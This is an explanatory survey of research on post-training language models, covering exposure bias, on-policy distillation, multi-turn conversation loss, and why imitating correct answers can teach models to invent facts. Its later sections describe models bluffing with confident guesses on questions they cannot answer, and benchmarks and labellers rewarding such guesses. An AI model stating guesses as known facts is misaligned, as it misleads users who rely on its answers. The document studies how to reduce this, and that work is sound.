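In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) look at whole answers instead of single tokens. ("Behavior cloning" is the imitation-learning term for what SFT does.) The SFT loss, summed over an answer's tokens, is the negative log probability of the whole answer, so SFT fits the model to the distribution of whole human answers even though the loss is computed token by token.

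The central step in their proof is simplest for an expert who always makes the same choice in the same situation. The learner and this expert write identical text until they first disagree. The chance that they disagree at least once in an answer is therefore the same whether the learner continues the expert's text or its own. In the example above, it is 63% either way.

Suppose that each complete answer gets a grade between 0 and R, and that the learner has n demonstrations. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's average grade then falls short of the expert's by at most

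8R · log(2N/δ) / n

where N is the number of different policies that the learner could end up with, a stand-in for the complexity of the model. The length T does not appear. When the expert's choices vary, as a human writer's do, the shortfall shrinks more slowly, roughly with the square root of n, so halving it takes about four times the data. But for grades on whole answers it still doesn't depend on length.

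This result needs two main conditions. The learner must be able to represent the expert's policy exactly, and it must use the same weights at every position, because otherwise log N itself grows with T. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, do share their weights across positions. Under these conditions, Foster and colleagues prove, no method with access to an expert during training can improve on plain imitation across the board. (*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* had already reached a similar worst-case conclusion about DAgger.)

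They do find special cases where interaction helps a lot. In one, the task has only two steps. The expert's first move is very complicated to imitate, but a poor first move is easy to repair. Plain imitation has to learn the complicated move, while a learner that gets corrections in its own situations can learn the repair instead. The advantage doesn't come from the length of the task, and the researchers admit that the example is contrived. Still, something like it seems plausible for writing. People open their answers in many ways, and a model doesn't need to reproduce all of them to continue well from its own usual opening.

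The experiments fit the theory well in two tasks, a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, where learners copied long runs about as successfully as short ones. In the task closest to language, the learner had to close a string of opened brackets of several kinds in the right order, and its shortfall grew with length. Foster and colleagues attribute this to longer strings requiring a more complex expert, and they show that a measure of the expert network's complexity rises with length. They may well be right, but ordinary writing also gets harder as it gets longer, because there is more to keep consistent. The bracket task may therefore be a better guide to language than the walking figure.

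### When the model cannot match the writer

The condition that the learner can represent the expert exactly is almost certainly false for language, because demonstrators have knowledge that the model lacks and the model has limited capacity. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that the length penalty returns without that condition.

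They measure error with the squared Hellinger distance between two distributions of whole answers:

D²(P, Q) = Σ (√P(y) − √Q(y))², summed over all answers y

The distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions with nothing in common. Suppose the best model the learner could produce is at distance 0.001 from the human distribution. Next-token training can produce a different model, whose distance is larger by a factor of about T. For 500-token answers (T = 500), ignoring constants, the distance would be 0.5 instead of 0.001.

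The demonstrations contain enough information to avoid this. Rohatgi and colleagues describe a method that compares candidate models on whole answers and comes within a constant factor of the best one, whatever the length, but it requires a search that is impractical for real models. They also prove that for a simplified kind of language model, under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm can remove the dependence on length from demonstrations alone.

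This supports the worry about compounding better than the driving analogy does, but it supports training on the model's own text less than it seems to. The researchers prove that any method that adds up a separate loss for each token incurs the factor of T, and their proof covers some methods that train in situations the learner itself produces. One of these is forward training, an early relative of DAgger that learns each step in the situations produced by the steps before it. The theorem doesn't apply to RLHF, which scores whole answers, but that doesn't prove RLHF does any better.

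The proof for this wider class of methods also relies on an extreme example, in which the models use separate weights for each position and the best model's distance from the expert is only 2⁻ᵀ. For a 100-token answer, multiplying that distance by 100 would make no noticeable difference. The result for ordinary next-token training doesn't need the distance to be so small, so it is more worrying in practice.

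### The same teacher on two kinds of text

Theory doesn't settle whether real models lose much by training only on human prefixes. Distillation allows a more direct test. In distillation, a smaller model (the student) learns from the next-token probabilities of a larger one (the teacher), so researchers can keep the teacher the same and change only the text it gives probabilities for.

In the usual version of distillation, the student adjusts its probabilities towards the teacher's at each position of a fixed text, written by people or by the teacher. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text, and the teacher gives its probabilities at each position. This is close to DAgger, with a model replacing the human who supplies each next token. The student gets no reward or score for the answer as a whole.

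The comparison also controls for negative feedback. In both versions, the teacher gives a probability for every possible token, so training lowers the student's probability for tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. The versions differ in the source of the prefixes the student learns from.

Agarwal and colleagues used T5, a family of models from Google. The teacher had about 3 billion parameters, and the three students had 77 million, 250 million and 800 million. All the students had been through SFT before the comparison began. The tasks were summarising news articles, translating English into German and solving school-level arithmetic problems.

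Averaged over the three student sizes, on-policy distillation improved on the starting student by 2.1 times as much as the usual methods did on summaries, 1.7 times as much on translation and 1.9 times as much on arithmetic. When the researchers mixed fixed and self-written text for the arithmetic problems, accuracy typically rose as the share of self-written text increased beyond a quarter.

During distillation, the smallest student was trained on its own summaries of 5% of the news articles, with no human summaries. It still did better than the same student after ordinary distillation on all the articles and their human summaries.

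However, the two versions differ in the variety of their training text as well as in the prefixes. For arithmetic, the fixed data held about 5,300 worked solutions, and training ran for 40,000 steps of 32 examples each. If all the training used the fixed solutions, the student saw each one about 240 times. A student that writes its own solutions gets new text every time, which may explain some of the gain on arithmetic. This is less of a concern for the summaries, where the full data set was large enough that the student saw each article only six or seven times.

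The benefit of on-policy distillation doesn't depend on a difference in size between student and teacher, although Rohatgi and colleagues' theory deals with a small student that can't match a large teacher. Agarwal and colleagues also tested students with the same architecture and size as their teacher. The teacher had trained on arithmetic solutions and got 20.5% of the test problems right, and the students started at 14.4%. On-policy distillation again worked best, and the students ended up better than their teacher.

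The teacher models in these experiments had gone through SFT on fixed text and were never trained to continue a weaker model's flawed sentences, but their feedback on such sentences still helped. This suggests that the larger model handles prefixes it never trained on reasonably well, which agrees with the self-recovery that He and colleagues found.

The gain was much smaller in the experiment closest to training an assistant. The students learned from a broad collection of instructions, and the researchers tested them on two sets of questions that the training had not covered. On-policy distillation raised accuracy by 2 percentage points on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and by 1 point on MMLU, a collection of exam questions. Reverse KL divergence did much better than forward KL here, so the source of the text doesn't explain the whole gain. But the students had to answer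 directly, without working through the problem first. A model that writes only a few tokens has little opportunity to go astray, so these tests may understate the benefit for longer answers.

On-policy distillation has since become a standard method. By 2026, Lambert was listing it among the main stages of post-training, alongside reinforcement learning and rejection sampling. But developers also use it to merge specialist models, so its popularity doesn't show how much exposure bias harms large modern models.

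### Could this be most of what RLHF adds?

Given these results, much of RLHF's gain might come simply from removing exposure bias. RLHF trains the model on its own text, and in distillation, such training can roughly double a student's improvement without any reward. The reward scores in the *Llama 2* paper also seem to support this, since the SFT model's answers already scored close to those of the RLHF models. One would expect a wider gap if RLHF were producing answers well beyond what people can write.

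The results on Reddit summaries from 2020 count against the conjecture. Exposure bias makes a model write worse text than the text it learned from, so removing it should raise the model to the level of the demonstrations but not far above it. The SFT model's share of summaries with full marks was only 3 percentage points below the posters' share, while the RLHF model's was 25 points above the SFT model's. Exposure bias could therefore account for about 3 of those 25 points.

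That ceiling isn't strict. Writers have different lapses, and a model that favours likely tokens will leave many of them out. It could therefore do better than its average demonstrator, which could mask a real loss from exposure bias. The summaries were also short, mostly under 50 tokens, so the model had little room to drift. The share could be larger for answers several pages long, but it would have to be many times larger before exposure bias explained most of the gain.

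The *Llama 2* scores don't support the conjecture much either. The gap between the two models is small, so there is little to explain, and the gap doesn't show which explanation is right. Meta's SFT model also often matched its annotators, so it probably wasn't going badly astray in its own text.

Agarwal and colleagues ran an experiment that separates practice from reward fairly well. They combined on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning, using a reward from a model that checked whether a summary followed from its article. The student wrote its own text throughout, and the researchers varied only the relative weight of distillation and reward. More weight on distillation brought the summaries closer to the human references but reduced the gain in factual consistency. With enough weight on the reward, the student's summaries became more consistent with the articles than those of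 its teacher, a model 12 times its size. The reward did not come from human preferences, but it changed the student in a way that practice under the teacher's guidance did not.

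## What happens when the earlier turns of a conversation are the model's own?

Exposure bias also arises between the turns of a conversation. In SFT on human dialogues, people wrote all of the assistant's earlier replies, but in use the model wrote them, and the user's messages respond to what it wrote. A bad reply therefore changes both the text the model continues from and what the user says next.

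### A wrong guess about snowballs

A school arithmetic problem in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) helps show how this happens. Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs five hours. In one version, the user gives these facts one at a time, starting with only the question "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?"

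Suppose a person playing the assistant asks the user how many snowballs Jay needs, how fast he makes them and whether he loses any. The user supplies all three facts, and the person answers "five hours". SFT on this conversation teaches the model to write "five hours" after a good question and a complete reply.

Now suppose the model is the assistant, and it guesses that Jay needs 30 snowballs, makes 30 an hour and loses none. It answers one hour. The user's next message corrects the two numbers but leaves out the melting, because the model's reply didn't include a question about it, so the model changes its answer to three hours. When the user adds that 2 snowballs melt every 15 minutes, the model keeps the three hours, works out that 24 melt in that time, and adds 72 minutes to replace them. Its final answer is four hours and 12 minutes, which is wrong because snowballs also melt during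 those 72 minutes.

After the first reply, every turn in this conversation differs from the human one, including the user's messages. The human conversation also has no example of an assistant dropping its earlier answer and starting again.

### How much models lose over several turns

Laban and Hayashi measured the loss on 600 instructions from six tasks, such as writing code, database queries and summaries. They split each instruction into pieces, and GPT-4o-mini, a small model, simulated a user who revealed at most one piece per message. The 15 models tested scored 39% lower on average than when they got the whole instruction at once. When the researchers listed all the pieces in a single message, the models kept about 95% of their performance, so rewording the instructions explains little of the loss.

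The team ran every conversation ten times. The models' near-best scores (the 90th percentile) fell by only 16%, but the gap between near-best and near-worst scores more than doubled. So the models could still solve many of the tasks, but their success depended much more on how the conversation went. Laban and Hayashi found that models tended to propose full answers too early, fill in missing details with assumptions, and rely too much on their earlier wrong attempts.

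Newer models still have the problem. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of test, scored from 0 to 1. Scores fell by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5, and 0.224 for the much smaller Qwen3-14B.

### Are the model's own replies to blame?

The loss may have other causes. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the root cause is a gap between what users intend and what models take them to mean, not a lack of capability. If so, the problem starts with what the user left out, and a human assistant might sometimes guess wrong too.

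To test the effect of the model's own replies, Li and colleagues took finished conversations, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", left the user's messages unchanged, and had the model write its last reply again. Across 2,973 conversations with five models, the average score rose by only 0.027, about a seventh of the average loss. Scores rose by 0.223 on Actions, where the model has to write commands for other software, but fell by 0.133 on code. In a smaller test, filler as long as the original replies worked equally well, so the gain didn't come from shortening the conversation.

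The small average combines effects in both directions. On tasks with right and wrong answers, the replacement made 51% of the failed conversations succeed but made 15% of the successful ones fail, probably in part because earlier replies can contain useful work. The user's messages also responded to the removed replies, and a user's answer makes less sense without the question it answers.

In *MAIGO*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found larger effects in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Deleting its earlier replies raised accuracy from 17% to 54% on Actions, from 60% to 78% on arithmetic, and by about 5 points on database queries and code.

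So a model's earlier replies can harm its performance, at least on some tasks. But neither experiment compared them with human replies of similar quality. A person's wrong guess might mislead the model just as badly. If so, the problem would be bad replies in general, rather than SFT having prepared the model only for human ones.

### Why training on the last reply isn't enough

RLHF could in principle remove the mismatch, because it trains the model on its own text. But *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan et al., 2024) points out that the usual method takes a stored conversation, treats everything up to the last user message as one long prompt, and trains the model only on its own reply to that message. A person or another model wrote the earlier replies.

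In the snowball example, this kind of RLHF could reward "five hours" after the human assistant's question. But the policy would never have to continue from its own guess, or learn from this training that asking a question would have led to a better conversation. The mismatch is smaller if the stored conversations came from people talking to a recent version of the same model, but it grows as training changes the policy.

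RLHF that trains only on the last reply leaves the turn-level mismatch in place, just as SFT does, so removing the mismatch can't be why this common form of RLHF beats SFT. Removing it could at most add further gains.

### REFUEL: going back to one turn

Gao and colleagues designed a method called REFUEL to get those gains. Each round has five steps:

1. The current policy talks with a simulated user, starting from a stored first message, for up to five turns.
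2. The program picks one of the policy's turns at random and goes back to it.
3. The policy writes a different reply there, and the conversation continues to its end with the same policy and simulated user.
4. A reward model scores both complete conversations.
5. Training adjusts the policy so that its preference between the two replies matches the difference in score.

Let s be the conversation up to the chosen turn, y and y′ the two replies, and R and R′ the scores of the finished conversations. If πₜ is the policy that held the conversations, the new policy π minimises the average of

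( (1/η) · [log(π(y | s)/πₜ(y | s)) − log(π(y′ | s)/πₜ(y′ | s))] − (R − R′) )²

where η controls the size of the update. As in DPO, taking the difference between two replies cancels the term Z, which would be very hard to compute. Suppose that y is the question about snowballs, y′ is the guess, and the conversation with the question scores 0.7 points higher. With η = 1, the target is to make the question about twice as likely as before relative to the guess, since e⁰·⁷ ≈ 2.

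The difference in later reward between one pair of conversations is noisy, because the user might have responded differently. But squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the average, so over many pairs the policy learns the average difference. REFUEL therefore doesn't need the second large network that standard reinforcement learning methods such as PPO use to predict how each conversation will turn out.

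### What changed turn by turn

Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-it, which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions. Llama-3.1-70B-it played the user, and GPT-4 compared the trained model's conversations with the original model's. Their single-turn method REBEL uses the same kind of regression as REFUEL, so its variants make the best comparison. In all four rows below, the replies compared in training came from the policy itself.

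| Replies trained | Earlier turns | Win rate at turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last only (REBEL) | Stored | 60.0% | 51.2% | 51.6% | 46.4% | 48.4% |
| Last only (REBEL) | Policy's own | 55.2% | 51.6% | 54.2% | 52.4% | 57.8% |
| Any turn (REBEL) | Stored | 58.3% | 53.2% | 53.8% | 51.0% | 54.6% |
| Any turn (REFUEL, round two) | Policy's own | 55.2% | 53.4% | 58.8% | 57.2% | 58.6% |

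Training on the policy's own history gave worse first replies but better fifth ones. This would be expected if the mismatch matters, because a first reply has no history. Each figure comes from 500 conversations and has a standard error of about 2 points, so REFUEL's 4-point lead over the row above it at turn five could be chance. The pattern is more convincing because training the last reply on the policy's own history also raised the fifth-turn win rate by 3.6 points with DPO, and by the same amount with another reinforcement learning method.

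The methods also differed in how much practice they gave with long conversations. About 54% of the training conversations with stored history in the table had only one turn, compared with about 20% of those with the policy's own history. More practice with long conversations could produce the same pattern, even if the policy's own words gave no benefit.

A second experiment largely avoids this problem. Gao and colleagues took the user's messages from existing datasets, which fixed the number of turns in advance, and the policy wrote all the replies. When REBEL was trained on last replies, replacing stored history with the policy's own raised the overall win rate from 79.6% to 80.2% on Anthropic's dialogues and from 70.4% to 73.4% on UltraInteract, a set of reasoning tasks. REFUEL reached 82.8% on Anthropic's dialogues and 79.6% on UltraInteract. So using the policy's own history seems to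 help only a little by itself here, though the experiment leaves out half of the mismatch because the users' messages couldn't respond to what the policy wrote.

### Judging whole conversations

REFUEL also has the reward model score a whole conversation instead of a single reply. This matters because, as Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) explain in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, a rater comparing a direct answer with a clarifying question can't easily tell which is better without knowing how the user would respond and what the model would do with the response.

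One experiment paired a model playing a teacher with a model playing a student who had particular learning habits, such as getting anxious during lectures. Both had learned by SFT from conversations written by Google's Gemini, which also judged the results. With 3-billion-parameter models, RLHF on single replies beat SFT in 71% of comparisons, while RLHF on whole conversations beat SFT in 90% and single-reply RLHF in 82%. With 770-million-parameter models, whole-conversation RLHF beat single-reply RLHF in only 55%.

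The advantage of whole-conversation feedback is separate from the mismatch. A policy can be trained on conversations containing its own earlier turns and still receive feedback on each reply, so these results don't show how much the history itself matters.

### Training against the loss

Zheng and colleagues trained models directly on piecing together an instruction given over several turns. Their method, MAIGO, uses on-policy distillation. The model generates all its own replies, and a slowly updated copy of it acts as the teacher. For the middle turns, the teacher receives the user's messages so far but not the model's earlier replies. For the final answer, it also receives the complete instruction. The teacher's main advantage over the model is therefore its cleaner input.

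The table gives Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average accuracy on arithmetic, software commands, database queries and code.

| Training | Whole instruction at once | Instruction over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 79.3% | 52.8% |
| SFT | 77.5% | 53.0% |
| GRPO, reinforcement learning on correct answers | 79.0% | 55.2% |
| RLSTA, reinforcement learning anchored to the whole instruction | 79.4% | 57.6% |
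| MAIGO | 78.6% | 66.1% |

MAIGO closed about half the gap between the two settings. When Zheng and colleagues left out the training on middle replies, multi-turn accuracy fell to 61.6%, so about a third of the gain depended on that training.

This is good evidence that training can reduce the loss, but weaker evidence that using the model's own history is what reduces it. None of the team's tests kept the cleaned-up teacher while replacing the model's own conversations with stored ones. GRPO also learns from the model's own samples but gained only 2.4 points, which suggests that much of MAIGO's gain came from the teacher's detailed guidance.

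### What simulated users leave unproved

The clearest gains in these experiments depend on models playing users. Gao and colleagues gave their simulator the conversation so far and told it to pretend to be the user and say what question it would ask next. A user simulated this way always has another question and is unlikely to give up, lose patience, or accept a wrong answer and leave. The same simulator appeared in both training and testing, so REFUEL may partly have learned to suit it. The test with ready-made messages avoids this problem, but its user messages don't change in response to the model's replies.

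It's also unclear whether simulating users makes the loss over several turns look larger or smaller. Laban and Hayashi think they probably underestimated it, because their simulated user rarely went off topic and always supplied enough information eventually. But real users often give most of the details at once, which could reduce the loss. Still, in a smaller experiment with 31 instructions and two models, splitting an instruction into just two messages clearly reduced reliability, so the effect doesn't depend on giving the model one fact at a time.

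None of the training experiments had people talk to the trained models and judge the results, so the gains from REFUEL, whole-conversation feedback and MAIGO are still unproven with human users.

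## Why can imitating correct answers teach a model to invent facts?

Demonstrations can teach a model to invent facts even when they are entirely correct, because a person may include a fact that the model doesn't know. Training on that answer may teach the model to state facts whether or not it knows them. This problem is different from exposure bias, which does harm when the model continues from its own flawed text.

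John Schulman of OpenAI, the first author of the paper on PPO, made this argument in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Progress and Challenges*, a talk at Berkeley in April 2023. He said that supervised learning isn't enough to stop a model from hallucinating, or stating plausible falsehoods. *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Goldberg, 2023) explained the argument at greater length the same month. Yoav Goldberg thought this reason might matter even more than his own, which concerns negative feedback.

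### A correct answer to the wrong model

One public collection of factual questions includes "Where is Benedict located?" The correct answer is Hubbard County. When researchers asked PaLM 2-S, a Google model, its answers included Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas.

Suppose a developer adds this question and its correct answer to the SFT data. If the model already knew the answer, training would strengthen its habit of recalling facts when asked, but this model doesn't know it. According to Goldberg, the model may memorise this one pair, which is harmless but doesn't help with any other question, or it may generalise and learn to name a plausible place with confidence. Developers use SFT because they want the model to generalise, so they are training for the second result.

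Conversely, if the writer didn't know where Benedict is and wrote "I don't know", a model that had the answer would learn to withhold it. The writer can't tell from the question whether the model has the answer. Goldberg points out that developers who train a small model on ChatGPT's answers have the same problem. The two models have learned different facts, so the small one learns to make up some answers and may learn to withhold others.

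He limits the argument to questions that the model must answer from memory. It doesn't apply to summaries, where the facts are in the prompt, or to short stories, which don't have to be factual.

Leo Gao (2021), in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, had already given a more general version. Let h be something that the writer knows and the model doesn't. The best possible imitation of the writer is then

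π(y | x) = Σₕ P(h | x) · P(y | x, h)

This amounts to guessing h according to the model's own beliefs and then writing as if the guess were known to be true. Suppose the model gives a 60% chance that a company dates from 1998 and a 40% chance that it dates from 2001. A perfect imitator writes "1998" in 60% of its answers and "2001" in the rest, always as confidently as if it had looked the date up. The SFT loss can't correct this, because this behavior already gives the lowest loss possible for a model with this knowledge.

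### How a score can tell the two cases apart

Suppose reinforcement learning scores a right answer 1, a wrong answer −3 and "I don't know" 0, and the model samples ten answers to a question it can only guess at. Two are right by luck, seven are wrong, and one is "I don't know", so the average score is −1.9.

If training weights each answer by its score minus this average, a right answer gets +2.9, a wrong one −1.1, and "I don't know" +1.9. The weights on the nine guesses add up to −1.9, so guessing as a whole becomes less likely. The right answer gets the largest weight, so the model partly memorises it, but that only helps with this question. Over thousands of similar questions, the right answers differ, while "I don't know" stays the same and can become a general habit.

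On a question the model does know, nine answers might be right and one might be "I don't know". The average score is then 0.9, and "I don't know" gets a weight of −0.9. The same scores here discourage abstaining, and nobody had to find out in advance what the model knew.

This only works if the model sometimes writes "I don't know". Goldberg suggests some supervised training on such answers first, so that the model produces some for reinforcement learning to reinforce.

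### How confident should the model be before it answers?

If the model's answer has a chance p of being right, its expected score under these rules is

p · 1 + (1 − p) · (−3) = 4p − 3

The expected score for answering is above zero, the score for abstaining, only when p is above 0.75. At 90% confidence, answering scores 0.6 on average, and at 60% it scores −0.6. More generally, if a right answer scores a, a wrong one b and abstaining c, answering has the higher expected score when p > (c − b)/(a − b).

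| Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Answering pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −3 | 0 | 75% |
| +2 | −3 | 0 | 60% |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| +1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| +2 | −3 | −3 | 0% |

Under the last two rules, the model should always guess, however unsure it is. So reinforcement learning can teach either caution or bluffing, depending on the scores people choose. Goldberg recommends a high score for right answers, a fairly low one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for errors, but he admits that this is hard to get right.

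The model also needs an internal signal of how likely it is to be right. Researchers call a model calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives with 75% confidence are right 75% of the time.

### What happens when a model learns new facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the first half of the argument on PaLM 2-S in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They first measured what the pretrained model knew by asking each question in ten prompts with different worked examples and collecting 17 answers per prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right.

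They then fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 questions, always with correct answers, and varied the share of unknown facts. No person, place or other item in the training questions or answers appeared in the test, so the model had to answer test questions from what it had learned in pretraining. The table gives test accuracy at the best stopping point and after 50 passes over the data. A fact is "firmly known" if the model's top answer was right with all ten prompts, and "partly known" if it was right with only some.

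| Facts in the training set | Best stopping point | After 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| All firmly known | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| All partly known | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Half known, half unknown | 43.0% | 38.8% |
| All unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% |

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. At the best stopping point, after 5 to 10 passes, it had learned most of the known facts but few of the unknown ones, and removing the unknown facts from the training set made almost no difference. The damage came later, as the model learned them. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a simple formula to all their runs:

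accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

where k and u are the known and unknown facts learned so far, each as a share of the training set. Learning every unknown fact in the half-and-half set should therefore cost about 4.2 points (8.3 × 0.5), which is also how far accuracy fell between the two columns.

Readers commenting on Goldberg's note objected that if fine-tuning changes all of a model's weights, and not just the last few layers, the model could simply learn the new fact, so it wouldn't be taught to make things up. The results from Gekhman and colleagues answer this objection. They changed all the weights, and the model eventually learned the new facts, but its answers to other questions got worse as it did so.

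A developer can avoid most of this harm by stopping training early. OpenAI trained InstructGPT's supervised baseline for 16 passes over the data, well past the best stopping point in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments. This is only weak evidence that the baseline suffered, because the model and data were so different. Gekhman and colleagues also tested only one model.

### Bluffing or forgetting?

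Schulman's claim is about questions the model can't answer, so these results don't quite test it. The models in the table never abstained, so accuracy mainly fell when a model gave wrong answers to questions it could previously answer. After 50 passes on unknown facts alone, the model got 56% of the firmly known test facts right, compared with 96% at the best stopping point. It may have learned to answer without recalling anything or forgotten the facts, and Gekhman and colleagues count both as hallucination.

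They favour the first explanation because the harm spread to kinds of question that weren't in the training set. For instance, learning where unfamiliar places are can make a model worse at saying who founded a company. But unknown facts affected these other questions only about a third as strongly, and forgetting could spread in the same way.

A newer finding suggests another way that training on correct answers makes a model less accurate. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), Sun and colleagues found that after a model learns new facts from training answers, it becomes more likely to use the names in those answers, even in unrelated contexts. On this account, the model makes errors because recently learned names turn up where they don't belong, and it need not have learned a general habit of bluffing.

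### What a model falls back on when it doesn't know

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that a model learns one best blind guess for all the training questions it can't answer, and gives that guess when asked another such question. They tested this on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and measured how unfamiliar a question was by how badly the pretrained model answered it.

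One experiment trained two models on multiple-choice exam questions with four options, A to D. The first model's target answers were spread evenly over the four letters. The second model's were also spread evenly for familiar questions, but for unfamiliar questions they were half B and half C. Both models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions moved towards an even spread, and the second model's moved towards half B and half C.

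The more important experiment used trivia questions and three sets of answers:

- With correct answers throughout, the model gave more and more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" as the answer to every unfamiliar question, the model increasingly said "I don't know" instead.
- With the same number of "I don't know" answers placed at random, the model abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

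The second and third models saw the same number of examples of abstaining, but only the second learned when to abstain. This comparison comes close to testing Schulman's argument directly, because a writer who can't see what the model knows will place "I don't know" more or less at random with respect to that knowledge. The result is also better evidence for a learned habit than the fall in accuracy that Gekhman and colleagues found, since forgetting wouldn't make a model's guesses follow the B and C pattern.

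Kang and colleagues then trained models with PPO on two sets of scores. Both gave +2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. When abstaining also scored −3, the models guessed on unfamiliar questions, since a blind guess among four options scores −1.75 on average. They abstained instead when abstaining scored 0. Both runs used reinforcement learning on the model's own answers, so the difference in behavior came from the score for "I don't know".

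### Can supervised learning do the same job?

The trivia experiment also undermines the claim that this problem requires reinforcement learning. The model that learned when to abstain did so through ordinary SFT, on answers the researchers chose after checking what the pretrained model knew. Developers can estimate what a model knows by asking it many times, which weakens Goldberg's argument that supervised training can't avoid the problem because we don't know what the model knows. These estimates seem fairly good, since no model in Gekhman and colleagues' single-category runs got more than 3.2% of the "unknown" test facts right.

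Gekhman and colleagues also tried this approach. They took the half-and-half training set and replaced the answer to every unknown question with "I don't know". At the best stopping point, the new model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Per 100 questions, this works out as follows:

| Training answers for unknown facts | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
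| The correct answer | 43 | 57 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 36 | 22 | 41 |

Wrong answers fell by more than half, while the number of right answers fell by about seven. With +1 for each right answer and −1 for each wrong one, the total rises from −14 to about +14. With −3 for each wrong answer, it rises from −128 to about −31, which is still worse than answering nothing. SFT trained this model to abstain reasonably well, but it provides no direct way to set the threshold at 75%. A developer would have to change the rule for which facts count as unknown and train again.

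The model was also too cautious on some questions. Only about 33% of the test questions were about unknown facts, so at least 8 of its 41 abstentions were on questions the pretrained model had sometimes answered correctly.

More training on these answers did much less damage. After 50 passes, the model still got 61.8% of the questions it answered right, though it answered slightly fewer questions.

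A simpler remedy is to leave unknown facts out of the supervised data. Gekhman and colleagues report that Meta kept the fine-tuning examples for Llama 3 in line with what the model had learned in pretraining. They also mention an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024), in which a model was more factual when trained on text from a pretrained model than on text from a version that could look things up. The second text presumably contained more facts new to the model. However, leaving out too much makes results worse, since training on partly known facts worked better than training only on firmly known ones.

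So it seems the training signal must depend on what this particular model knows. Reinforcement learning provides such a signal automatically, but supervised data can too. The disagreement is partly about terminology, because Goldberg counts any method with an external scoring function as reinforcement learning, and checking the model's sampled answers before writing the training data comes close to that.

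Reinforcement learning still has practical advantages. Gekhman and colleagues needed more than 15 million model answers to sort the facts, and the labels describe the pretrained model, so they may become less accurate as training goes on. Long answers are even harder to handle, because "I don't know" can't simply replace a whole biography. As Kang and colleagues point out, somebody would have to rewrite the biography without the unfamiliar details. Reinforcement learning avoids this rewriting because the score can subtract points for each false statement.

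### When people reward a confident guess

Schulman's argument depends on a score that penalises falsehoods, whereas RLHF uses a score fitted to people's preferences. Suppose labellers would give +1 to a right answer, −3 to a wrong one and 0 to "I don't know", but notice only half of the wrong answers and score the rest as right. A wrong answer then gets −1 on average, and the confidence above which the model should answer drops from 75% to 50%. If labellers notice only a quarter, a wrong answer averages 0 and the model should always guess. These numbers are invented, but labellers are probably least likely to catch errors about obscure facts, which are also the facts a model is least likely to know. RLHF could therefore encourage bluffing where it does the most harm.

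*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) finds a similar incentive in the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses when it is unsure will therefore score higher than an otherwise identical model that admits it is unsure, so developers who train for high scores will favour guessing. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave a different wrong date each time.

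Santosh Vempala, one of Kalai's co-authors, argues in a talk with the same title that post-training makes hallucination worse when it penalises "I don't know" as much as an error, because this destroys the model's calibration. He proposes the kind of scoring shown above, with +1 for a right answer, 0 for expressing uncertainty and a negative score for an error. His work on this is theoretical, so it identifies the incentives but doesn't measure how strongly real models respond to them.

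Kalai and colleagues also show that hallucination starts before any fine-tuning. A pretrained model will state some falsehoods even if its training text contains none, because facts like birthdays follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Imitating demonstrations can then add to this problem or fail to remove it.

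The evidence on whether RLHF reduces hallucination in practice is mixed. Kalai and colleagues cite RLHF and DPO among the methods that have reduced hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. A labeller has a good chance of recognising those falsehoods, unlike a wrong birthday. However, a reader commented under Goldberg's note that the InstructGPT paper shows the supervised models making up less than the RLHF models. Another replied that this was true only of the largest model, and by a small margin. But OpenAI measured this on tasks where the facts were in the prompt, which Goldberg's argument doesn't cover.

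Reward models can have the same problem as the policy. If people give high scores to answers full of facts unfamiliar to the reward model, it may learn to give high scores to unfamiliar claims in general. Kang and colleagues tested this by training two reward models from Llama 2, one on GPT-3.5's answers and the other on answers by Llama 2 itself, which mostly got unfamiliar facts wrong. An automatic fact-checker scored both sets of answers, adding 2 points for each true fact and subtracting 3 for each false one. On unfamiliar topics, only the first reward model gave scores that were much too high.

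The researchers then used each reward model to train a policy with PPO. The table gives the average share of true facts in each policy's answers.

| Training | Biographies | Plots of films and books |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 47% | 45% |
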